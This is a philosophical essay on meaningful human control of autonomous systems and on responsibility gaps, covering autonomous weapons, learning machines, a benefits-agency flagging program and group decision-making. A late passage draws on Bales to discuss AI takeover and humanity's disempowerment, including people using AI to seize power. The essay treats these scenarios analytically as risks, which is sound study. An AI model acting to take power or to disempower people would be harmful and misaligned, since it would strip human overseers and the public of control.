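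This reply relies heavily on tracing, especially if Veluwenkamp is right about normative reasons. If a system had to follow people's actual intentions, somebody would need to have those intentions. But normative reasons are facts, such as a street being full of children, and a machine could respond to them without any connection to what a particular person thinks. On that reading, a machine meets the tracking condition if it acts as people have reason to want, but whether it acts for them depends on tracing.

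### The unlawful commander

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who has an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. She knows this but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and she gains it. The weapon does not respond to some important moral reasons, or to many relevant features of its surroundings. Yet they conclude that it is under meaningful human control and that she meets both of their conditions. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to.

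They accept this result because they do not think control guarantees good behaviour. A carpenter who hits someone with a hammer controls it as fully as one building a cupboard. Their account is meant to identify when people can fairly be held responsible for what a system does, and the commander plainly can be. She planned the attack, understood the weapon and got what she wanted. If the account implied that she lacked control, she would have an excuse, and a more ruthless choice of weapon would give her a better one.

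This result is hard to reconcile with their definition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant *moral* reasons. A wish to gain an advantage by unlawful means is hardly a moral reason. They say that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question, but anyone who uses the laws of war to answer it will conclude that the commander's weapon does not meet the definition.

The conflict is sharper on Veluwenkamp's reading, which requires the weapon to track normative reasons. The presence of civilians in its path then counts against the attack whether or not the commander cares, but the weapon does not respond to it. Some philosophers, whom Veluwenkamp calls reason internalists, hold that people have only those reasons that connect with their own motives. If the commander has no motive that would lead her to spare civilians, they could say that she has no reason to spare them,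 and so the weapon is not failing to track any reason. But as Veluwenkamp notes, many people find it hard to believe that a villain has no reason to behave better.

She is responsible under either reading because she knew what the weapon would do and launched it anyway. Tracking motivating reasons is enough to explain why the attack was hers, but tracking normative reasons would be a better test of whether an army should have the weapon. A treaty that required only meaningful human control, and defined it as tracking motivating reasons, would let the army keep the weapon, although the laws of war would still forbid her attack.

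## Must someone understand the system and answer for it?

The unlawful commander is easy to hold responsible because she knew what her weapon would do. With a system that learns, there may be nobody who knew what it would do. The software company's engineers may be unable to explain why the benefits program wrongly flagged a particular claimant, and the caseworker who confirmed the flag may know even less. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such a mistake.

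### Machines that learn

The best-known argument for this conclusion comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict and influence what it does.
3. Nobody can adequately predict or influence some of the things that learning machines do.

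It follows that nobody is responsible for those things, even when they do harm.

Matthias uses the example of an operating manual to explain the link between control and prediction. The operator learns from the manual what a machine will do in normal use, and she accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. Everyone knows how a candle works, so someone who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode and the user could not have anticipated it.

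No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn when and where people need them. One keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The lifts learn by trial and error, so they must make mistakes to improve. Their manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

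Matthias thought people could not realistically give up such machines, so morality and law would have to deal with the gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he suggested a notion of "quasi-responsibility" might help. In 2023, he told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple. That is a different complaint, since a company rich enough to ignore the rules may still be able to predict what its products will do.

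Whether learning machines are unpredictable depends on what counts as a prediction. Matthias considers the reply that engineers can predict them statistically, for instance by knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform almost as well as they can, but he rejects it because statistics do not rule out errors. But people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. A drug company may know that a pill will harm one patient in a thousand without knowing which one, and it is still responsible for selling the pill and for what it tells doctors. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a side issue. It seems more central than that, because people decided to sell the lifts. Similarly, the robot dog's maker did not need to foresee the gallop to limit the dog's speed.

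Matthias also accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible, and that this can be acceptable. In one of his cases, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Society bears the loss as an accident. In a second version, the vehicle has learned to steer itself and falls into a hole. If the first loss leaves no troubling gap in responsibility, it is unclear why the second does. The main difference is that somebody chose to send a machine that would make mistakes as it learned, while nobody chose the sandstorm, so it is easier to find a responsible person in the second case.

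### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow thinks an army must not use a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills, though he accepts that accidents happen in every war. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were.

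Sparrow imagines a future aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither its sensors nor its orders were at fault. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all.

- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the army then took the risk. An aircraft that learns from experience may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them with parents whose children have left home.
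- The commander took a risk when she sent the aircraft, as an officer does when he fires long-range artillery. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence its actions without determining them.
- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering of a kind that can move others to sympathy or remorse. A machine that suffered in this way would be a moral person. Sending it into battle instead of a soldier would then defeat the purpose, which was to keep people from being killed.

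Sparrow thinks that having a person approve each attack would not solve the problem for long, because armies will want weapons that act faster than people can. Even now, approval is not enough if the person relies on what a program reports. A fighter pilot may see other aircraft only as icons that a program has marked as friendly or hostile, and if a mark is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting.

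Sparrow's argument is weakest where it clears the commander of responsibility. He says the sense in which a machine could choose differently must remain "somewhat mysterious". If being able to choose differently only means that nobody can reliably predict the machine, his own comparison with artillery suggests that the commander is responsible. He uses child soldiers to try to show that something can fall between a shell and a responsible agent. A child can decide whom to shoot without understanding the moral significance of killing, so the child is not fully responsible, yet the adults who gave the orders do not control what the child does.

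But few people would excuse those adults. An officer who arms children and sends them into a town knows roughly what may happen there. He is responsible for at least some of it because of what he did beforehand, even if he had no control over them once they left.

### The drunk driver

A drunk driver may be unable to control her car by the time she hits a cyclist. She is still responsible, because she chose to drink knowing that she would be driving and might cause an accident. Philosophers say that her responsibility "traces back" to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

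Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems that involve many people and machines. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who helps design or use a system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects because of her role.

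Tracing answers Matthias by locating control at an earlier time. The benefits agency's managers cannot predict or influence each result of a learning program, but they could decide whether to install it, and they could find out beforehand how often it made mistakes. Tracing also explains why the officer who arms children is responsible.

Several people may share responsibility for an automated system, such as one that makes an airliner swerve when another comes too close. Pilots normally let this system act because there may be only a split second, but they can override it, for example if the other pilot has obviously overridden his own. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check before she flies whether the equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she could have checked and did not, she may be responsible for a collision she could not prevent in the air. But she has to rely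 on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them failed in his duty, the responsibility may be his. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

The first requirement can be hard to meet. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, writes that before using an autonomous weapon, a general would need to consider factors including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where she plans to use it, how quickly her staff could switch it off, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because an official procedure tells them to. They also doubt that commanders will always meet the second requirement, since people who rely on computers for decisions may come to feel less responsible for those decisions.

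Tracing does not always lead to someone who deserves blame. Drinking before driving is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, but installing a carefully tested program is not. Suppose the agency's managers had good reasons for accepting about 30 mistakes a month and had a sound procedure for correcting them. When a mistake happens, tracing leads to people who can explain their decision, apologise and pay the claimant what she is owed, although they may have done nothing wrong.

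### What the engineers know and the caseworker doesn't

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person meet both requirements at the same time. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect the commanders to take responsibility for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one requirement, which leaves a responsibility gap.

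The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose it never ordered an audit, and only the software company's engineers know how often the program is wrong about seasonal workers. The engineers do not feel responsible for suspensions, because the contract says that a caseworker confirms every flag. The caseworker knows that her name is on each decision and that claimants will hold her to account. But nobody has told her about these errors, and she thinks the program is hardly ever wrong.

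In a typical month, 60 of the 300 flags concern seasonal workers. About 18 of those are wrong, as are about 12 of the other 240. The caseworker has a reason to find these mistakes. If she knew how they were distributed, she could spend six minutes on each seasonal worker's claim and one minute on each of the others, and still finish in ten hours. The engineers do know, but they see no reason to look for the mistakes because they regard that as her job.

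This case differs from the ones that worried Matthias. People can predict the mistakes well enough to reduce them, but the information does not reach the person who needs it. The agency could solve the problem by telling the caseworker the error rates. It could also make one of its managers responsible for the suspensions and require the company to report the program's known weaknesses to her.

The words "in a position to understand" make it harder to say whether the agency's original arrangement fails the test. The caseworker could have written to the company to ask about errors. The engineers could have realised that a clause in a contract would not satisfy a claimant who had lost her rent money. If these possibilities are enough, somebody probably meets both requirements and there is no gap. It seems fairer to ask what each person had a realistic chance to learn in her job. The caseworker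 had little chance to learn about the errors, with two minutes per claim and no documentation, while the engineers had the figures in front of them. On that reading, the engineers are responsible even if they don't feel responsible.

### One person or several?

Someone can meet this condition by understanding what a system can do and how it may affect people. It may be unrealistic to expect one person in a large organisation to understand the whole system, just as no single engineer knows every part of an airliner. A manager can know how often a program is wrong, about whom and in what circumstances without being able to read its code.

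People can also share responsibility for a disaster that none of them fully understood. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) lists several causes: a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. This was a problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible but it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible.

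People can also share responsibility for an outcome when no single contribution made a difference by itself. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses three people who each pour some of a substance into a lake, unaware of one another. Two portions are enough to poison it, so the lake would have been poisoned even if any one of them had poured nothing. Yet all three seem equally responsible. By the same reasoning, three reviewers who approve a faulty program cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that two approvals would have been enough.

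These cases suggest a less demanding version of the tracing condition, in which each serious danger has someone who understands it and answers for it, but no one person has to understand everything. On the ferry, one person might have answered for the doors and another for the bulkheads.

But dividing the dangers in this way would not have helped the claimants. The engineers had assumed that the caseworker would examine every flag carefully, and the agency had assumed that the flags were reliable enough for a quick check. The arrangement might have worked if either assumption had been true. The best reason for insisting on a single person is that somebody still has to understand how the engineers' work and the agency's fit together.

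One informed person may also not be enough. A junior engineer might know exactly what the program does to seasonal workers and realise that those workers could rightly blame her. If her superiors ignore her reports, she cannot correct anything, yet she appears to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not be satisfied, because they say tracing should ensure there are people "capable and motivated" to prevent harm. Their formal definition mentions understanding, but it would be better if it also mentioned the authority to act on it.

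### An argument that there are no gaps

Other philosophers think that responsibility gaps do not exist. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that when a machine does harm, either nobody deserves blame or somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, deserves it indirectly. They accept that blame requires control, but think that someone can be to blame without having directly controlled the machine.

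They return to the subject in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), *Artificial agents*, and argue that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame for a machine's act is fitting but no human being can be blamed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
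3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

The second step is open to doubt. A man who has lost all his money arguably still has a reason to repay his debts, although he can't. Sparrow could also accept the whole argument, because his complaint does not depend on blame being fitting. He says that armies should fight in a way that lets someone answer for the deaths. That demand makes sense even when no one can answer for them, just as it makes sense to say that an agency should have put someone in charge of a program when it did not.

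Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see gaps where there are none. One mistake is to assume that every harm deserves blame. If a man's mother needs urgent care, he does nothing wrong by breaking a promise to help a friend move house. Other people have an excuse, like the driver whose tea was drugged, or are exempt from blame, like young children.

Another mistake is to stop looking for who is responsible too early. If a factory worker is injured because the safety officers never installed a guard on a machine, the safety officers have no excuse, even though the people running the machine that day may have one. If engineers' negligence causes a driverless car to crash, the engineers may be nowhere near it. Anyone who uses a machine in order to avoid blame for harm deserves blame for doing so.

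Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Sparrow's comparison with a human who would face a war crimes charge for bombing surrendering soldiers. They think a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult soldier, and when a toddler breaks something, people do not feel that someone must be blamed. The toddler comparison explains why the machine is not to blame, but it does not show that the deaths are acceptable or that nobody else is responsible, since parents who leave a toddler alone with a loaded gun bear serious responsibility for what happens.

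Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view may leave victims dissatisfied. Suppose ten engineers each make a slip too small to deserve blame, and the slips together cause a death. If nobody could have been expected to notice how the slips would combine, they would have to call the death a blameless accident. The victim's family may still feel that somebody ought to answer for it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces this kind of disagreement to an older one in philosophy about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that even if responsibility gaps exist, they are not necessarily a problem.

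*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) agrees that the present concept is defective but would revise it rather than drop it. It proposes two narrower concepts: "epistemic responsibility gaps", for problems about what people know, and "control misalignments", for problems about control.

### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real danger is a control gap. By their definition, a machine has a control gap if the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. For example, a driverless car does not understand why it should avoid hitting a cyclist, but it should behave as if it did. The people in charge face a control gap when they have less control over a system than they should, whoever is responsible.

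They measure the gap by the risk to other people. A drunk driver has a control gap because she exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if she gets home safely. A sober driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes may cause as much harm as a drunk driver, but the risk she imposed was acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, since people can forgive human failings.

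Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, according to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks. For example, a regulator might require drones to keep away from built-up areas. This approach lets people act before anyone settles who is to blame. If the program makes too many mistakes about seasonal workers, the agency should stop using it on them or check those claims properly, even while its lawyers are arguing with the software company.

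A drawback of defining the gap by risk is that a machine can be safe without being under human control. The imagined machine that outlives its builders and always acts on the right moral reasons would have no control gap, although nobody answers for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept this because they regard meaningful human control as only one of four ways to close the gap, along with safety engineering, social control and giving the machine its own moral agency. People who value human control for its own sake will want more than an acceptable level of risk.

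### What a commander controls

Sparrow's argument fails if the commander has enough control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) grants for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He aims to support the more general idea that superiors can be responsible for what their subordinates do.

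He bases his notion of control on the power to bring about or prevent an outcome. Commanders often have this power without carrying out the act themselves. A captain decides whether a patrol goes out, where it goes and what its orders are, though she does not aim the soldiers' rifles. She can also prevent them from shooting anyone by keeping them in camp. A commander who can launch a weapon or leave it in its container has a similar power over whether it kills anyone.

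But a commander may control whether a weapon causes harm without controlling which harm it causes. She can prevent all harm by withholding the weapon, but if she uses it, she may be unable to ensure that it destroys tanks and spares bulldozers. If so, she is responsible for taking the risk, but it is less clear that she is responsible for each death as if she had picked the victim. To be responsible for each death in that way, she needs a bounded prediction whose limits distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

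A soldier who understands an order can refuse to shoot civilians, and if he shoots them anyway, he and his commander are both responsible. When the subordinate is a machine, nobody at that level shares the commander's responsibility. The commander may still have control, but the army has more reason to make sure she understands the machine she is sending.

Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues that states should prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but that some weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable under strict conditions. He relies on collective moral responsibility, which concerns groups as well as commanders.

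### Taking responsibility without control

Another response to Matthias is to require less control for responsibility. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, distinguishes strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which is partial or indirect. He thinks Matthias requires strong control, but that weak control is enough for blame. So he accepts that responsibility requires control, but rejects Matthias's account of what control involves.

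Khomkhunsorn still finds two gaps, neither about blame. The first arises when people do not experience a system's results as their own and so feel no duty to explain them. He cites research suggesting that automation can act as a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. The second arises when people do too little to prevent harm because they are unaware that others may rightly hold them to account. The software company's engineers illustrate both gaps. They may well be to blame, but this does little to help the claimants if it never occurs to the engineers that the suspensions concern them.

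*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* also distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. It criticises both those who call the responsibility gap insoluble and those who dismiss it as a false problem, and it argues that a new law or technical tool will not be enough to solve it.

The duty to explain does not depend on having been in control. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a man who suddenly slaps the woman he is talking to. She may demand an explanation even if it turns out he had a seizure. His explanation shows that he is not to blame, but she was still right to ask. Similarly, before anyone knows whether the mistake was avoidable, a claimant may ask the agency why it stopped her payments.

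Van de Poel and Sand also think that people can take responsibility for things they do not yet control. Martin Luther King and Greta Thunberg committed themselves to causes far beyond their individual power. This forward-looking responsibility consists of seeing to it that something happens, and it can lead people to acquire control they did not have. The philosopher Robert Goodin says that someone who is responsible in this way must make sure that a process exists to bring about the result, check from time to time that it is working, and change it if it is not.

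A new manager at the benefits agency could take responsibility for the program in this sense on her first day, when she knows almost nothing about it. She could then order an audit, get the company's error figures and ask for the power to pause suspensions. After a few months, she might control much of the program she had at first only promised to look after.

Van de Poel and Sand keep the rule that people are blameworthy only for what is within their control. The manager's promise therefore does not make her blameworthy for the payments a seasonal worker lost the year before she arrived. She can repay him and explain what went wrong, but if he wants to know who was at fault, she will have to look for people who could have prevented the loss at the time.

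## Which people have to be in control?

People who call for human control often don't specify whose control they mean. If the new manager at the benefits agency gets the power to pause suspensions, the program comes more fully under human control, but only the manager has gained that control. A claimant who has lost her rent money has no more control over the program than before.

In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) name five parties who may lose control of an AI system: its users, its developers or manufacturers, people who do not use it, other stakeholders, and society at large. One party can lose control while another keeps it. For example, a program may rank job applicants exactly as the employer wants while the applicants have no control over how it ranks them.

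Abbink and colleagues find two ideals in the notion of meaningful human control. The moral ideal is that individuals should keep control and responsibility within a complex technical system. The political ideal is that society should keep some control over how technology develops. The first can be met without the second. For example, a surgeon might have excellent control over her robot in a country where nobody outside the industry had any say in whether hospitals should use robots.

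### Designers, operators, subjects and governments

Robbins, who proposed envelopes as a way to control machines, has also examined who the "human" in human control might be. He considers designers, operators, the people subjected to a system, and governments.

Designers have the most control at the beginning, when they can still decide not to build something. When Google joined Project Maven, an American defence project to use AI in war, some of its engineers objected. An operator can refuse to use a weapon, but by then it exists and somebody else can use it. Designers also choose the data. One skin-cancer program that does poorly on darker skin was trained on pictures that included 2,436 with a recorded skin colour, and only ten of those showed darker skin. A doctor can allow for this, but she can't add the missing pictures. But the designers may not know which patients she will use the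 program on.

The operator deals with the individual case. Many countries require a licence to drive a car or fly a plane because a trained person can prevent much of the harm these machines might do. Training is not enough if the operator has nothing to check the machine's result against, as was the case for the official who interviewed Eyal Weizman about his visa waiver. Robbins considers control illusory unless the operator can correct or override mistakes.

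People subjected to a system usually can't change what it does, but they may be able to change their own behaviour. When Robbins cycles through the city, he looks drivers in the eye to check whether they have seen him. If a driver hasn't, he slows down or changes course. He can't use eye contact with the passenger of a driverless car to check whether the car has detected him. He has therefore lost some control over his own safety, even though he never controlled the other cars. A team at Princeton built a device that pedestrians could wear to help driverless cars recognise them. It might restore some of that control, but it puts the burden on people who may gain nothing from the cars.

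Governments decide which systems people may build and use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. But a government can't watch every system in operation, and it may depend on companies for information. Robbins cites the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner that Boeing helped to certify and whose failures killed hundreds of people.

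The four parties control different things, so giving one party more control doesn't make up for another's lack of it. For example, a government can pass a good law that still leaves cyclists unable to tell whether a car has detected them.

### Who has a claim to control?

These roles describe what people can do, but not who ought to have control. A group might matter morally because of its competence, its authority, its influence on outcomes or the effects it will suffer. At the benefits agency, different people qualify on each of these grounds.

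The software company's engineers have the technical competence, since they know how the program works and how often it is wrong about seasonal workers. Legislators have the authority to decide who is entitled to benefits, and the agency's managers have the authority to run the scheme. Anyone who can change the result has causal reach, including a technician who could switch off the servers. The result mainly affects the claimants, but it also affects their children, their landlords and the taxpayers who fund the benefits.

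No single ground is enough to settle who should be in control. If only competence mattered, a private company could decide whose payments stop. If only authority mattered, a minister who had never seen an error rate could set the cut-off alone. The ability to change the system isn't enough either, because a thief who stole the administrator's password would have that ability but no right to use it. If everyone affected had an equal say in everything, people defrauding the agency would help decide how it detects fraud.

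It makes more sense to let each ground support a different kind of control. Competent people should judge whether the evidence about the program is good enough. People with authority should decide which outcomes are acceptable and how much risk of failure to tolerate. Being able to affect the system creates duties more than rights. The technician needs to know when to switch off the servers, and somebody needs to protect the password. People who may lose their income should be told why, be able to object, and have any mistake corrected before they lose their homes. Even someone who is cheating may ask for the evidence against them, though they may not set the cut-off score.

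The grounds for giving people control can still conflict. Suppose a higher cut-off would reduce the wrong flags from 30 a month to 15 but let 100 more overpayments through. The engineers can estimate these numbers, but their technical competence doesn't qualify them to decide how many overpayments to accept to avoid one wrongful suspension. Claimants and taxpayers are both affected and may disagree about this. Somebody with authority has to decide and be able to defend the decision to those who lose by it.

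### Can a group control anything?

A group can have control in Dennett's sense only if there is something the group wants. Pedestrians who keep stepping into a road can stop the traffic, but the crowd has no view about whether the traffic should stop. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a random crowd in a town centre is not integrated enough to count as even a simple kind of agent, while a well-organised expert panel or a central bank's monetary policy committee may be. Unlike the crowd, the panel has an organisational structure for forming collective judgments.

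In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) says such a structure must enable the group to identify its possible choices, evaluate them, choose one and carry it out. The philosopher Peter French thinks companies do this through an organisation chart, which sets out people's roles, and through policies on how to make decisions. A company with these can keep pursuing the same plan after everyone who drew it up has left.

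Voting seems an obvious way to turn many people's judgments into one. Suppose three officials, Amara, Boris and Clara, must decide whether the benefits agency should deploy its program. They agree that it should do so if and only if the program is accurate enough and the procedure for appeals works. They vote as follows:

| Official | Is it accurate enough? | Do appeals work? | Should the agency deploy it? |
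|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | yes | yes | yes |
| Boris | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's judgments contradict each other, although each official's are consistent. The majority holds that the program is accurate enough, that appeals work and that the agency should not deploy it, even though everyone agreed that the agency should deploy it if the first two conditions were met.

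*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes this problem, called the discursive dilemma, from legal scholars who noticed it in courts. Three judges had to decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant had broken it. A majority answered yes to each question, but only one judge answered yes to both and so found the defendant liable. The outcome depends on whether the court counts votes on the two questions or on the verdict.

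### Why another voting rule doesn't help

A different rule, such as requiring two-thirds of the votes, might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can always solve it while meeting three conditions:

- The rule must accept any set of votes, as long as each member is rational.
- It must not matter which member cast which vote.
- The rule must treat every proposition in the same way, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition.

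They also require the group's judgments to be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts).

The three officials' votes show why this is impossible for a group of three. Two officials accept "the program is accurate enough", two accept "appeals work", and two accept "these are not both true". Since the rule ignores who cast each vote and treats all propositions alike, the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because completeness requires a group that rejects the third statement to accept that the first two are both true.

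The contradiction can be common. Suppose each official has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each premise, independently of the other premise and of colleagues. A committee of three will contradict itself about 12 per cent of the time. In a very large committee, about 60 per cent will accept each premise but only 36 per cent will accept both, so a contradiction is almost certain. If the chance is 80 per cent instead, about 64 per cent will accept both premises, so a contradiction is very unlikely.

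### What should the system follow?

The dilemma makes it harder to say what it means for a system to track a group's reasons. Suppose the agency asks its engineers to make the program pause whenever the officials' judgments no longer support using it. If the engineers use the officials' votes on accuracy and appeals, the program keeps running. If they use the votes on whether it should run, it stops. Both designs respond to the officials' votes, but the officials as a group have no single consistent set of reasons for the program to follow.

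List and Pettit describe several ways for a group to avoid this, each of which gives up one of the conditions. The officials could discuss the matter until they can be ordered from most trusting to most sceptical, so that on each question everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. This would happen if Clara came to doubt the appeals procedure as well. The majority would then agree on every question with Boris, who is in the middle and whose judgments are consistent. But discussion may not have this effect.

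The agency could instead let its director settle any contradiction. Or it could vote only on accuracy and appeals and accept whatever conclusion follows. It would then deploy the program even though two of its three officials opposed deployment.

These solutions also affect who has control. A director who settles contradictions has more control than her colleagues. A chairwoman who can choose which questions to put to a vote may be able to choose the result. Members can also misstate their views. If Boris knows that the agency will count only the votes on accuracy and appeals, he can stop the deployment by voting that the program is inaccurate, even though he doesn't believe it is. A program that followed the recorded votes would then be responding to a judgment most of the officials don't hold.

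A group's decisions must also be consistent with its earlier ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they vote on whether to cut other spending. Each majority may be sincere, but the party may no longer be able to do everything it has voted for. Its members would then have to revise at least one decision. People who control a system together also need a procedure for revising decisions that conflict.

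### When every member was against it

A group can even decide to do something that all of its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and they can bear the loss. Each employee accepts a different two of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase even though every premise has a majority. If the company decides by voting on the premises, it will buy the guard.

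In the same way, an agency could deploy a program that every one of its officials considered unready. If the program then stopped the wrong people's money, each official could truthfully say they had opposed it. In the problem of many hands on the Zeebrugge ferry, several people had neglected something, but here each official may have voted carefully and honestly. They may still be at fault for accepting the voting procedure and not objecting when they saw its result, but that is different from being responsible for choosing to deploy a bad program.

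Philip Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that such cases are a reason to hold the organisation itself responsible. A company, university or church can be fit to be held responsible if it faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of its options, and can choose accordingly. Its members may have excuses that the organisation lacks, so holding it responsible isn't redundant, even when some members are also responsible for their own parts.

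Courtenage gives the example of a chemicals company that saves money by dumping untreated waste in a river. If the chief executive dictated the decision, she may be responsible. But the directors may have decided together, following policies that bound each of them. In that case, the company itself can still have known what the waste would do, compared the saving with the harm, and chosen the saving. Whether a particular organisation can know, compare and choose in this way depends on how it works in practice.

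The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the opposing view, that only individual human beings can be morally responsible. This view assumes that facts about individuals can in principle explain everything groups do. The discursive dilemma is consistent with this assumption, since the officials' votes and the rule for counting them fully explain what the agency did. But it shows that nobody can work out the agency's decision just by asking what most of its members wanted.

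Other critics accept that companies could be responsible but see no point in saying so, because people can get the same results in other ways. For example, a court can order a company to pay compensation without deciding whether it deserves blame. The penalty may also fall on the wrong people. If a court fines the benefits agency, taxpayers pay, and some of them are claimants. The critics are right that blaming an organisation is often a poor way to punish anyone. But identifying the organisation as the party that must change can still be useful, because replacing Amara, Boris and Clara would not change the voting procedure.

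Armies have commanders, written orders and procedures for reviewing weapons, so they seem to meet Pettit's conditions as well as companies do. If an army's lawyers, testers and buyers each approve one aspect of a weapon and nobody judges it as a whole, the army may be responsible for a decision that no officer made. A commander who knowingly launches the weapon in unsuitable conditions is still responsible for doing so, even if the army is responsible too.

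Courtenage argues that most machines can't be responsible for their choices, even if an organisation, which isn't a human being either, can be. Their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind those choices, so the machines are like a person whom somebody has secretly manipulated. An organisation also has designers, but it works through people who can make choices of their own. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its designers had determined very little about it.

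### Control by humanity

People who worry about very powerful AI sometimes want humanity to stay in control. But humanity is more like the pedestrians than the expert panel, because it has no organisation chart, policies or agreed way of voting.

The weapons talks in Geneva are one attempt to create a procedure for collective control, in which governments act for their populations and decide by consensus. Requiring unanimity avoids the discursive dilemma, because judgments that every member shares can't contradict one another if each member is consistent. But it leaves many questions undecided, and a government that can block an agreement doesn't thereby control anyone else's weapons.

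"Humanity is in control" could also mean only that some human beings are in control, which would guarantee little. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) considers "disenfranchisement" as one possible outcome of AI systems acquiring a great deal of power. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that human beings lack influence over how civilisation develops. That influence could come from consulting everyone democratically, but also from the whims of a dictator. So if one man ruled through obedient machines, humanity as a whole would not have lost its influence to AI, even though nearly everyone would have lost theirs.

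Bales doesn't recommend such a world. He also mentions that a group of people might use AI to seize power and so disempower everyone else. To explain how people can lose power, he distinguishes power over others from power to achieve things. Roughly, one person has power over another if she can get him to do what he otherwise wouldn't. This need not be bad. A basketball coach decides how her players train and who plays where, but they have agreed to this and it helps them. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate. He suggests that one mark of illegitimate power may be that its holder can use it against people's interests or without regard to them.

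Power to achieve things is the capacity to do many different things, and Bales is particularly interested in the capacity to build a good life. One person can gain this power without taking it from anyone else. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients she cures can do more too. Domination, by contrast, always requires someone who is dominated. But even the power to achieve things can come at others' expense if people acquire it by taking scarce resources such as land or money.

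It matters who controls a machine because control can give some people power over others. Suppose a manager at an agency wants to stop payments in a district that votes for the opposition. If caseworkers make the decisions, she needs dozens of them to go along with it, and some may refuse or tell a newspaper. If a program makes the decisions, she may only have to change a setting. Making the program more responsive to her would then give her more power over the claimants and leave them worse off.

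Other kinds of control don't have this drawback. If the agency tells claimants which figure triggered a flag, the claimants can correct it, and the managers lose nothing they should want to keep. The managers may even gain some control, because they can learn from the corrections where the program goes wrong.

### Is it good to want complete control?

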